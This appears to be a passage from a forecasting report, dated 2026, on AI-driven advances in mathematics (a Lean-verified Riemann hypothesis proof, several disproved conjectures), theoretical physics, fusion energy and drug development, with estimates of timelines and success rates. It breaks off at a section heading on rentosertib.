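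Alpöge, a number theorist who released a full proof on 20 November, worked very differently from Sumner. He had been collaborating with Claude for months and had prepared for this problem since his student days. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's timeline dates the decisive work from 6 October to 16 November. The proof grew out of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used decades earlier to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, a repetition that has no obvious counterpart in ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it through a long chain of "theta lifts", a known technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote,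 as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Alpöge did not publish a paper. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, so he released only the Lean code, which had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and no comments.

Volunteers began testing the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the same day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files and confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent kernel checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled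 the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before. Several kernels had also accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

These checks make an error very unlikely. They also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not for the wider families that some mathematicians include in the generalised hypothesis.

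Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, soon shortened the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that their version of 25 November has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and that it passed every check a day later. A readable explanation is taking longer. Rubinstein's own guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

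### The other main results of 2026

Three of the results in the table below are counterexamples or faster methods that contradicted what most specialists had assumed. The Jacobian conjecture says that if polynomial formulas define a map, and a quantity computed from them called the Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, then other polynomial formulas can reverse the map. Claude showed that the conjecture is false.

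Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, overturned two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could do substantially better. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, that saves under 2% of the steps before counting any extra overhead, so the result matters almost entirely for theory. The second assumption concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the new method lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

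The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions was that any space that can be continuously reshaped into a four-dimensional sphere can also be smoothly reshaped into one. OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also say there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

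In analysis, OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how strongly waves can concentrate. Local smoothing implies the Kakeya conjecture, that a set containing a needle in every direction cannot be too small in a certain technical sense.

| Result | Date | Age of the problem | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture, disproved | By August 2026 | 87 years (1939) | Anthropic staff gave Claude a prompt that included encouragement |
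| 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, disproved | 5 October 2026 | About 30 years for 3SUM | Two computer scientists simplified and strengthened a proof by an Anthropic model |
| Local smoothing conjecture, proved, and with it Kakeya in every dimension | 26 October 2026 | 35 years (1991) for local smoothing | Outside experts advised OpenAI on the release and organised groups to study the proof |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, disproved | 4 December 2026 | At least 44 years, since Michael Freedman settled the non-smooth version in 1982 | Mathematicians had developed the approach that one of the two proofs uses |

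### How often attempts succeed

The best evidence on how often attempts fail comes from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

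The share of problems the model fully solved must be lower than that, because the 372 include partial progress. OpenAI also chose the list, and a different 4,000 problems might have given quite a different rate. But the models spent little effort on each problem. OpenAI says they averaged three hours per result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A second attempt or a larger team of agents might well succeed on some of the other 3,600 or so problems, as happened with the bound on the zeta function's zeros after 650 ideas had failed.

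So 9% is a reasonable first guess for the chance that one cheap attempt by a model from October 2026 solves a typical problem from such a list. It is a poor guide to the chance of solving a particular famous problem, which is probably much harder, though a company may be willing to spend millions of dollars on it. The 9% is also a rate per attempt, so a forecast with a deadline would need to convert it to a rate per year.

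### Does AI only recombine known ideas?

A common objection to these results is that AI recombines what people have already discovered, and this largely describes them accurately. Claude obtained its bound on the zeros by joining two existing lines of research, and the Navier–Stokes proof completed a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had designed. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its Yang–Mills construction rests. One of the two disproofs of the smooth Poincaré conjecture uses mathematical tools that Kim Morrison had developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted by this but warned that the disproof might be "nonsense", because only the other one had a Lean version so far.

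Recombination is less clearly a serious limit, because human mathematicians build on each other's work too. Grigori Perelman, who proved the original Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, turned down the Clay prize because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had used, deserved a share. The Riemann proof also shows how much can be achieved by combining existing work. A number theorist quoted in Torres says that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and that very few people know all of it well enough to combine it. AI has not clearly invented a major new theory because a problem needed one. Problems are therefore better prospects if the tools to solve them already exist somewhere in the literature, although it is often hard to tell whether they do until someone has solved the problem.

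### Proofs that nobody understands

The second common objection, that people are left without understanding, is stronger. When Maier wrote in late November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. This matters because mathematicians usually value a famous problem for the methods its solution brings, which they can use elsewhere. OpenAI seems to accept the point. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

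Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says on Proofs and Prompts that he believes results that Lean has verified, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" and he won't know they are true until he has studied them himself. By that standard, mathematicians don't know that most of the theorems they use are true, since few have read all the proofs. But for older theorems, somebody had read the proof and could answer questions about it.

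A proof that nobody understands is still useful. Thousands of published papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the results that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption. AI may also help explain the proof, as the rapid shortening of his code suggests, though shorter code is not in itself an explanation. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but warn that a rushed effort to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do "lasting damage".

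The Clay Mathematics Institute similarly awards its prizes only after a solution has been published and then accepted by mathematicians for at least two years. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute added that its principles concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The Riemann hypothesis is solved in the sense that outsiders can verify the answer, because the result has passed a Lean check, but it is still far from earning a prize.

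### Which Millennium Prize Problems remain open

Three of the seven problems now have complete solutions, a fourth is half solved, and three are open.

| Problem | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Perelman proved it in 2002–03, without AI |
| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI proved blowup with a smooth outside force; the Clay Institute is evaluating the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude proved it; the Clay Institute is waiting for people to understand the proof |
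| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | OpenAI proved that the theory exists; the mass gap is open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open; OpenAI has announced partial results |
| Hodge conjecture | Open; OpenAI has announced partial results |
| P versus NP | Open; nobody has announced a credible solution |

The mass gap is the statement that the lightest particle in Yang–Mills theory has a mass greater than zero. The Clay Institute will pay only for a proof of both the theory's existence and the mass gap. The five physicists and mathematicians who reviewed OpenAI's existence proof accepted it on 9 November, but 陳 reports that they did not yet fully understand it.

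The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is that, for an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, a function built from the equation can be used to tell whether it has finitely or infinitely many solutions in fractions. In *Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?*, Bischoff (2026) ranked the five problems open in mid-September by the order in which most experts expected AI to solve them, and put this conjecture first. The Riemann hypothesis and half of the Yang–Mills problem were then solved before it, so even well-informed rankings of this kind deserve limited trust.

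For the Hodge conjecture, a company would first need a formal statement that experts trust, and one attempt at one needed 10,000 lines. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet confirmed its partial results on the Hodge conjecture or the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which is that solving a standard logic puzzle with n variables takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. This does not settle P versus NP. For this puzzle, "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a method could be much slower than that but still faster than exponential.

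## Fundamental physics and fusion energy

AI already calculates very well, so it helps most with physics problems held up mainly by calculation. Superconductors and turbulent plasma are examples, because physicists know the governing equations but can't solve them accurately enough. For quantum gravity and dark matter, physicists have many theories but lack the data to choose between them. They also know most of the science behind a fusion power plant, but the remaining work is mainly engineering and will take years of building, however good the calculations are.

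### Theories that lack data

General relativity describes gravity, and quantum mechanics describes particles. Both have passed every test so far, but simple attempts to combine them give meaningless infinite answers at extremely short distances. String theory and loop quantum gravity are rival ways to avoid these infinities. Their predictions probably differ clearly only near the Planck energy, about 10¹⁵ times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) points out that AI can generate more theories, but that nobody can test those either.

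AI could still make progress if mathematics narrows the choice of theories. Some string theorists suspect that only one theory can be consistent. Proving this would be a problem in mathematics, where AI is strong, but somebody would still have to check that the theory describes our universe.

AI might also propose cheaper experiments. In 2017, for example, two groups of physicists proposed testing whether gravity alone can entangle two tiny objects (link their quantum states). A positive result would be evidence that gravity has quantum properties, obtained without a giant collider. It would not show which theory of quantum gravity is right, and nobody has yet isolated heavy enough objects well enough to try the experiment.

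Judging by its gravity, dark matter outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one, but nobody knows what it is made of. The LZ experiment in South Dakota monitors ten tonnes of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground, for the faint flashes that a dark matter particle might cause. AI can help distinguish such flashes from those caused by ordinary radioactivity, and could search old data for signals that people missed. But it can't make dark matter particles hit the xenon more often, so physicists still have to wait or build a bigger detector.

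### What AI has done in theoretical physics

Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 results that physicists had worked out but never published, so no model could have memorised the answers. Such problems take leading experts about a day each, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of them. By the time the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was scoring nearly 90%. When the researchers showed it the human answers to the questions it had apparently got wrong, it found errors in most of those answers. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, and each problem cost under $3 to run.

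Raju does not plan a second version of his test because "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations". The test shows that AI can carry out a calculation someone has set, but neither it nor TasteVal shows whether AI can choose a fruitful question.

AI has also produced new results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) concerns an interaction that many physicists had expected never to happen between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A group of physicists had worked out the simplest cases by hand, but got very long expressions. GPT-5.2 simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula. Harvard (2026) reports that the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

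One of them, Alexandru Lupsasca, who also works for OpenAI, called this "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, described the result as genuinely new but asked how far the method would generalise. The interaction requires either momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no collider can produce it.

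OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* describes how the team then used GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. The calculation uses a low-energy approximation that all theories of quantum gravity have to reproduce, so it doesn't help physicists choose between them.

More recent work has tried to make established theories more rigorous. The Standard Model describes the known particles and every force except gravity. For the strong force, physicists can replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, that a computer can handle. The weak force is harder because it acts only on "left-handed" particles, and the obvious lattice versions add unwanted right-handed partners. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting the company, describes using GPT-6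 Astra to turn an idea for a solution into a detailed proof. He calls the result a candidate definition.

Similarly, OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists changes none of the theory's predictions. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists have long used the theory through well-tested approximations and simulations. A rigorous proof would matter mainly in a disputed case where the approximations were in doubt.

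AI probably makes more difference to daily work. *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026) reports that language models have proposed faster ways to calculate what happens when particles collide. *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* (Dumé, 2026) describes help with a problem that had held up one physicist for ten years. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas told Kagan-Kans that he gives Astra one of his old papers to check each day and gets comments on nearly every one.

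Huxiu reports that submissions of high-energy theory papers to the main preprint server have risen about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. Some of the extra papers may be worth little. Huxiu also says that AI has not yet led a major discovery in physics. This is compatible with Lupsasca's claim if "major" means learning something new about nature, because the gluon, Yang–Mills and lattice results are all about what existing theories imply.

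### Known equations that are hard to solve

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but every known one needs either very low temperatures or very high pressure. Physicists know the quantum equations for the electrons inside it, but the calculation is too large. In a simplified material where each electron can point only up or down, each added electron doubles the length of the full description. With 300 electrons, the description contains more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

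AI can learn useful approximations from smaller calculations and from experiments. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted about 380,000 stable crystals, of which laboratories had independently made 736. Most of the predictions were therefore untested, and some chemists doubted that many of them were both new and useful. A promising superconductor also has to be tested in the laboratory. Other groups had to make LK-99 themselves before they could reject the claim that it was a superconductor.

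Plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei, presents a similar problem. Small swirls in it carry heat outwards, and a full simulation has to follow both the swirls and the whole machine. Physicists discovered in 1982 that enough heating makes a plasma suddenly hold its heat much better, a state called H-mode. They could not reliably predict how much heating this takes until a Swiss team published a model, as *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reported in November. Before then, engineers designed machines using rules fitted to past experiments, so a missing theory does not always stop the engineering.

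A neural network can imitate a slow simulation. European researchers trained one, QLKNN, on 300 million calculations from an existing turbulence model. In 2020 tests, it cut simulations from hours to tens of seconds, and the predicted temperatures and densities differed from the original model's by about 1% to 15%. This speed lets researchers try thousands of ways of running a fusion machine. But the network also reproduces any errors in the model it learned from, so researchers still have to compare its predictions with measurements of real plasma.

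### The conditions for fusion

Fusion plants will mostly burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine to make helium and a neutron. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explains that the fuel must be dense and hot enough, and hold together long enough. The Lawson criterion quantifies these requirements.

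Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature and τ the confinement time, which is the energy in the plasma divided by the rate at which energy leaks out. Fusion heats the plasma because the helium stays inside it, and a plasma that heats itself without outside help has ignited. For deuterium and tritium at the best temperature, ignition requires roughly

n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

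Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnets, might contain 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV and would then need a confinement time of about two seconds. Laser fusion makes the fuel more than a hundred billion times denser, so a confinement time of about a ten-billionth of a second can be enough.

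Raising the temperature from 1 keV to 15 keV also makes the fuel fuse about 40,000 times faster at the same density. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that General Fusion, a Canadian company, passed 1 keV in October.

### Target gain and plant gain

Target gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. Plant gain is the electricity a plant generates divided by the electricity it uses to run, and it must be above 1 for the plant to have any electricity to sell.

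The National Ignition Facility set its record on 7 April 2025, which still stood in February 2026. The figures for energy delivered and released come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. The laboratory has not published that shot's electricity use, but AIP gives a figure of about 300 megajoules (MJ) for each 2 MJ shot. The facility has no turbine, so the last row assumes that a plant could turn 40% of the fusion energy into electricity.

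| Stage | Energy |
|---|---|
| Drawn from the grid for the lasers | About 300 MJ |
| Delivered to the target | 2.08 MJ |
| Released by fusion | 8.6 MJ |
| Electricity a plant could have made from it | About 3.4 MJ |

The target gain was 8.6 / 2.08, or 4.13. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, gives about 4.2, using a slightly lower figure for the laser energy. The plant gain would have been about 3.4 / 300, or 0.011, even if the rest of the plant had used no electricity. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion* puts the electricity use at around 400 MJ, which would make the plant gain even lower.

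The two gains are linked by

plant gain ≈ laser efficiency × target gain × efficiency of making electricity

The lasers turn only about 0.7% of their electricity into light on the target, so breaking even would take a target gain of about 360. Lasers that were 10% efficient would need a target gain of only 25. Livermore plans an upgrade for 2032 that should release more than 30 MJ from 2.6 MJ of laser light, a gain of about 12. The facility's main purpose is research for the US nuclear weapons programme, and it was never meant to be energy efficient. A laser power plant would also have to fire several times a second, while the facility fires about once a day.

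The tokamak counterpart of target gain is Q, the fusion power divided by the power used to heat the plasma. Q excludes the electricity for the magnets and cooling, as well as the losses in the heating equipment, so a machine with a Q of 10 can have a plant gain well below 10.

### AI in fusion research

A tokamak operator has to adjust many magnets at once to keep the plasma away from the walls. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported doing this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. The program was trained in a simulator and then adjusted 19 magnetic coils on a real tokamak 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and, in one case, held two plasmas at the same time. A 2023 follow-up made the shapes up to 65% more accurate in simulation and cut training time to a third or less.

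Reinforcement learning can also prevent some instabilities. In 2024 a Princeton-led team described a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that could predict a tearing instability, a break in the magnetic structure, about 300 milliseconds in advance, early enough to adjust the machine and avoid the instability. Large tokamaks need this kind of control because a sudden loss of plasma can damage their walls.

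In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company building a tokamak called SPARC. The partners are using TORAX, DeepMind's fast plasma simulator, to look for the best ways to run SPARC before it starts. They also want AI to control the plasma and spread its heat over the walls. SPARC had not started operating by late August 2026, so no gain from AI had been measured on the machine itself. For a related design task, Princeton researchers and CFS trained a network to find which parts of SPARC's inner wall lie in the shadow of others and so escape the worst heat. The network cut the calculation from about 30 minutes to milliseconds.

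AI may matter more for stellarators, which confine plasma with twisted magnets and do not need a large electric current in the plasma. They are steadier than tokamaks but much harder to design, because small changes in shape can let fast particles escape. In 2025, a team led by University of Texas researchers reported that a model trained on simulated particle paths finds these leaks about ten times faster than the standard accurate method.

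For laser fusion, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes an AI system that took a hand-drawn sketch of a fuel capsule and a request in plain English, ran thousands of simulations and produced a new design. But a shot's energy yield also depends heavily on manufacturing. The laboratory's record shot released 8.6 MJ, while an earlier shot with the same design released only 5 MJ. The laboratory attributes the increase to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy.

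### Current schedules

In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an August post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". CFS designed SPARC to reach a Q above 10, so it has some margin for reaching 1. The company has tested 13 of the main magnets, the part that outside experts had worried about most. SPARC could reach a Q of 1 either by running the magnets at full strength or by putting the plasma into H-mode at a lower field. These are good reasons to expect SPARC to work eventually, though they are less useful for predicting when.

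Investors have been willing to fund fusion development. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) raised $1 billion, after raising $863 million the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). CFS has also published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of its planned power plant, ARC, according to Proctor's *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (2026). NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, reports that Pacific Fusion broke ground in New Mexico in August.

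| Machine | Stage | Builder's target |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (CFS, Massachusetts) | Close to starting in August 2026 | Q above 1 in 2027 |
| ITER (international, France) | Under assembly | Research from 2034; deuterium–tritium fuel from 2039; Q of 10 |
| Pacific Fusion's demonstration machine (New Mexico) | Broke ground in August 2026 | By 2030, more fusion energy than the machine stores for each pulse |
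| Orion (Helion, Washington state) | Building work began in 2025 | Electricity for Microsoft from 2028 |
| ARC (CFS, Virginia) | Design | Electricity in the early 2030s |

*These are the builders' own dates, and fusion projects have often missed theirs.*

SPARC and ITER will not generate electricity, so neither can meet this report's 30-day test for fusion. Of the machines in the table, only Orion and ARC could. Helion's date for Orion is the earliest, but the company would have to go from experimental machines to a working power station within a few years. ARC depends on what CFS learns from SPARC.

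### What AI doesn't remove

Neutrons carry about 80% of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion. They knock atoms in the surrounding metal out of place and create helium inside it, which can make it brittle. AI can suggest tougher alloys, but engineers still have to expose samples to similar neutrons for long enough to see how they age. No existing source can match the intensity and duration of neutron exposure in a fusion plant. Spain is building a source for this purpose, IFMIF-DONES, which should start operating in the 2030s.

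Tritium is scarce because half of it decays every 12.3 years. The world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, mostly from Canadian reactors, while a plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year. Plants will therefore have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. To cover losses, a plant must make slightly more than one tritium nucleus for each one it burns. Nobody has done this at the scale of a plant. In July 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) joined a British programme to test the process (*CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*, 2026).

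Construction takes time even when the design is finished. Suppose a company needs 12 years to get from first design to a working plant, and spends four of them on design and analysis. AI that did this work instantly would save those four years. It would save more if robots sped up construction or better simulations made a prototype unnecessary, but a company would need a lot of confidence in its simulations to skip a prototype costing billions of dollars.

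A plant also needs a licence. In 2023 US regulators decided to regulate fusion plants more like particle accelerators than fission reactors, which should make approval quicker. AI can help prepare the safety case, but regulators still have to review the tritium handling and radioactive waste, and local communities may object to the site.

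## From drug candidate to approved medicine

A new medicine also needs a regulator's approval, and getting it usually takes longer than designing the drug. The developer has to show in human trials that the drug is safe and works, and most drugs fail. AI could reduce the failures by designing better drugs. People disagree about whether it could also make the trials much shorter.

### The stages and their success rates

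Development starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, improve it, and choose one version as the candidate. Researchers then test the candidate in animals to look for harmful effects and work out a safe first dose for people.

Phase I usually tests the drug in 20 to 100 people to study its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II tests for early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve the drug.

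In the table, the times and the older pass rates come from BIO, the US biotechnology trade association. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University estimated the costs, which are averages for each drug that enters a phase, in 2013 dollars. The newer pass rates are from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

| Stage | Average time | Cost per drug tested | Pass rate, 2011–2020 | Pass rate, 2014–2023 |
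|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | $25 million | 52% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | $59 million | 29% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | $255 million | 58% | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | – | 91% | 91.8% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | – | 8% | 6.7% |

A drug must pass every stage, so its chance of approval is the product of the four rates. For the newer figures this is

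0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

or about one in 15. Chancellor based these rates on 10,954 programmes, each of which is one drug for one disease, so a drug that a company tests against three cancers counts three times. The odds also differ a lot by field, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for lung disease. At 6.7%, the chance that at least one of Isomorphic's 17 programmes succeeds drops from the 83% calculated earlier to 69%.

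An influential 2014 study put the overall success rate at 10.4%, so it has fallen by about a third. This is partly because companies now look for signs of benefit as early as Phase I and drop weak drugs sooner, which saves money. But that change alone should have raised success rates in Phases II and III, and those have fallen too. Chancellor suggests that companies have already developed many of the easier drugs, and that new ones have to compete with good existing treatments.

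Developing an approved drug now costs about $2.6 billion, compared with about $5 million in the 1960s, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). The $2.6 billion includes spending on drugs that failed and the returns investors could have earned elsewhere.

### If AI doubled Phase II success

If AI raised the Phase II pass rate from 28% to 56% and changed nothing else, the chance of approval would also double, from 6.7% to 13.4%. AI has the most room to help in Phase II. If every drug passed that phase, 24% of those entering trials would win approval, compared with 14% if every drug passed Phase I and 12% if every drug passed Phase III.

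Doubling Phase II success would cut direct spending on trials by about 30% per approval, from $1.3 billion to $900 million. At current rates, each approval takes about 15 drugs in Phase I, seven in Phase II and two in Phase III, and the $1.3 billion comes from applying the costs in the table to those numbers. Doubling Phase II success would halve the number of drugs needed in Phases I and II, but companies would still need to test two in Phase III. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* gives a similar figure for the saving, estimating that a company moving from median to top-quartile Phase II success saves $383 million per approval.

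No individual drug would reach patients sooner. The same number of drugs entering Phase I would also lead to twice as many Phase III trials. These trials would compete for patients and doctors, which could slow them down.

### The latest start for approval by 2035

OpenAI reports that trials took 89.8 months on average in 2014–2018, and that the FDA now takes 9.9 months to review an application. These add up to 8.3 years, so a typical drug would have to enter Phase I by about September 2027 to be approved by the end of 2035. If the process takes 10.5 years, which is BIO's average, the drug would have had to enter Phase I by mid-2025.

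| Assumption | Time from Phase I to approval | Latest start for approval by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| BIO average | 10.5 years | Mid-2025 |
| Average trials, then FDA review | 8.3 years | September 2027 |
| Trials 20% shorter | 6.8 years | March 2029 |
| All trials done in one year | 1.8 years | March 2034 |

The third row uses a consultancy's estimate, which OpenAI cites, that AI tools could cut time in trials by more than 20%. The last row follows a suggestion by Amodei.

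These are averages, and urgent drugs can go much faster. But for cancer and Alzheimer's to be "relics of the past" in under a decade, as Amodei predicts, most of the drugs responsible would have to be in trials already or enter them very soon, unless trials get much shorter. A project that chose its target in December 2026 and reached Phase I in a fast 30 months would win approval in about 2037 if it then took the average 8.3 years.

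### How AI-discovered drugs have done

Companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that the label covers both drugs that AI developed from start to finish and drugs for which AI only helped find a starting molecule. The FDA doesn't record whether a developer used AI. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference analysis that counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase I.

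Two groups have compared success rates. Jayatunga and colleagues, whose counts appear in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, studied drugs from companies built around AI. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a comparison of smaller companies, limited to programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified.

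| Group | Phase I success | Phase II success |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2014–2023 (Chancellor) | 47% | 28% |
| AI-discovered drugs (Jayatunga and colleagues) | 21 of 24 | 4 of 10 |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies, latest three years (Roland) | 75% | About the same as similar companies' other drugs |

Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at making well-behaved molecules but has not yet made choosing a target less risky. That fits the numbers, but there are other explanations for the Phase I result. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, object that most AI programmes use familiar targets and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. A small company may also be reluctant to drop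 one of its few drugs after Phase I. Roland's figures largely rule out this last explanation, because they compare small companies with each other, and because weak drugs that passed Phase I should then have failed more often in Phase II.

The Phase II evidence is too thin to show whether AI-enabled drugs do better than others. With four successes in ten, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, which is consistent with either no improvement or a doubling. If AI-enabled drugs pass Phase I 75% of the time and otherwise do as well as the industry, their chance of approval would be 10.6%, compared with 6.7% for the industry, and about nine in ten would still fail.

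Several early AI drugs failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a cancer drug that Exscientia stopped developing after a competitor's results suggested the approach didn't work well. BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug had disappointing results.

In January 2025 Isomorphic's founder, Hassabis, hoped to have its drugs in trials by the end of that year, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*, reported that none had entered trials by January 2026. If Isomorphic's first drug started Phase I in January 2027 and took 8.3 years from there to approval, it would be approved in spring 2035. Novartis, one of Isomorphic's partners, thinks AI could eventually cut five years from drug discovery, but its head of biomedical research, Fiona Marshall, suggested that algorithms can't replace safety trials in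 people.

No regulator had approved an AI-discovered drug by autumn 2026, but one approval may be close. World Pharma Today reported that Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib succeeded in two Phase III trials in 2025, with over half of patients having clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. IntuitionLabs says that it then beat an approved rival in a direct comparison, and that the FDA plans to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027. However, zasocitinib may not count as AI-discovered, because it came from physics-based simulations that began around 2016 and its target was already well established. About 92% of drugs pass review, so a forecast that the first AI-discovered drug will win approval by March 2027 depends almost entirely on whether zasocitinib counts.

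### Rentosertib

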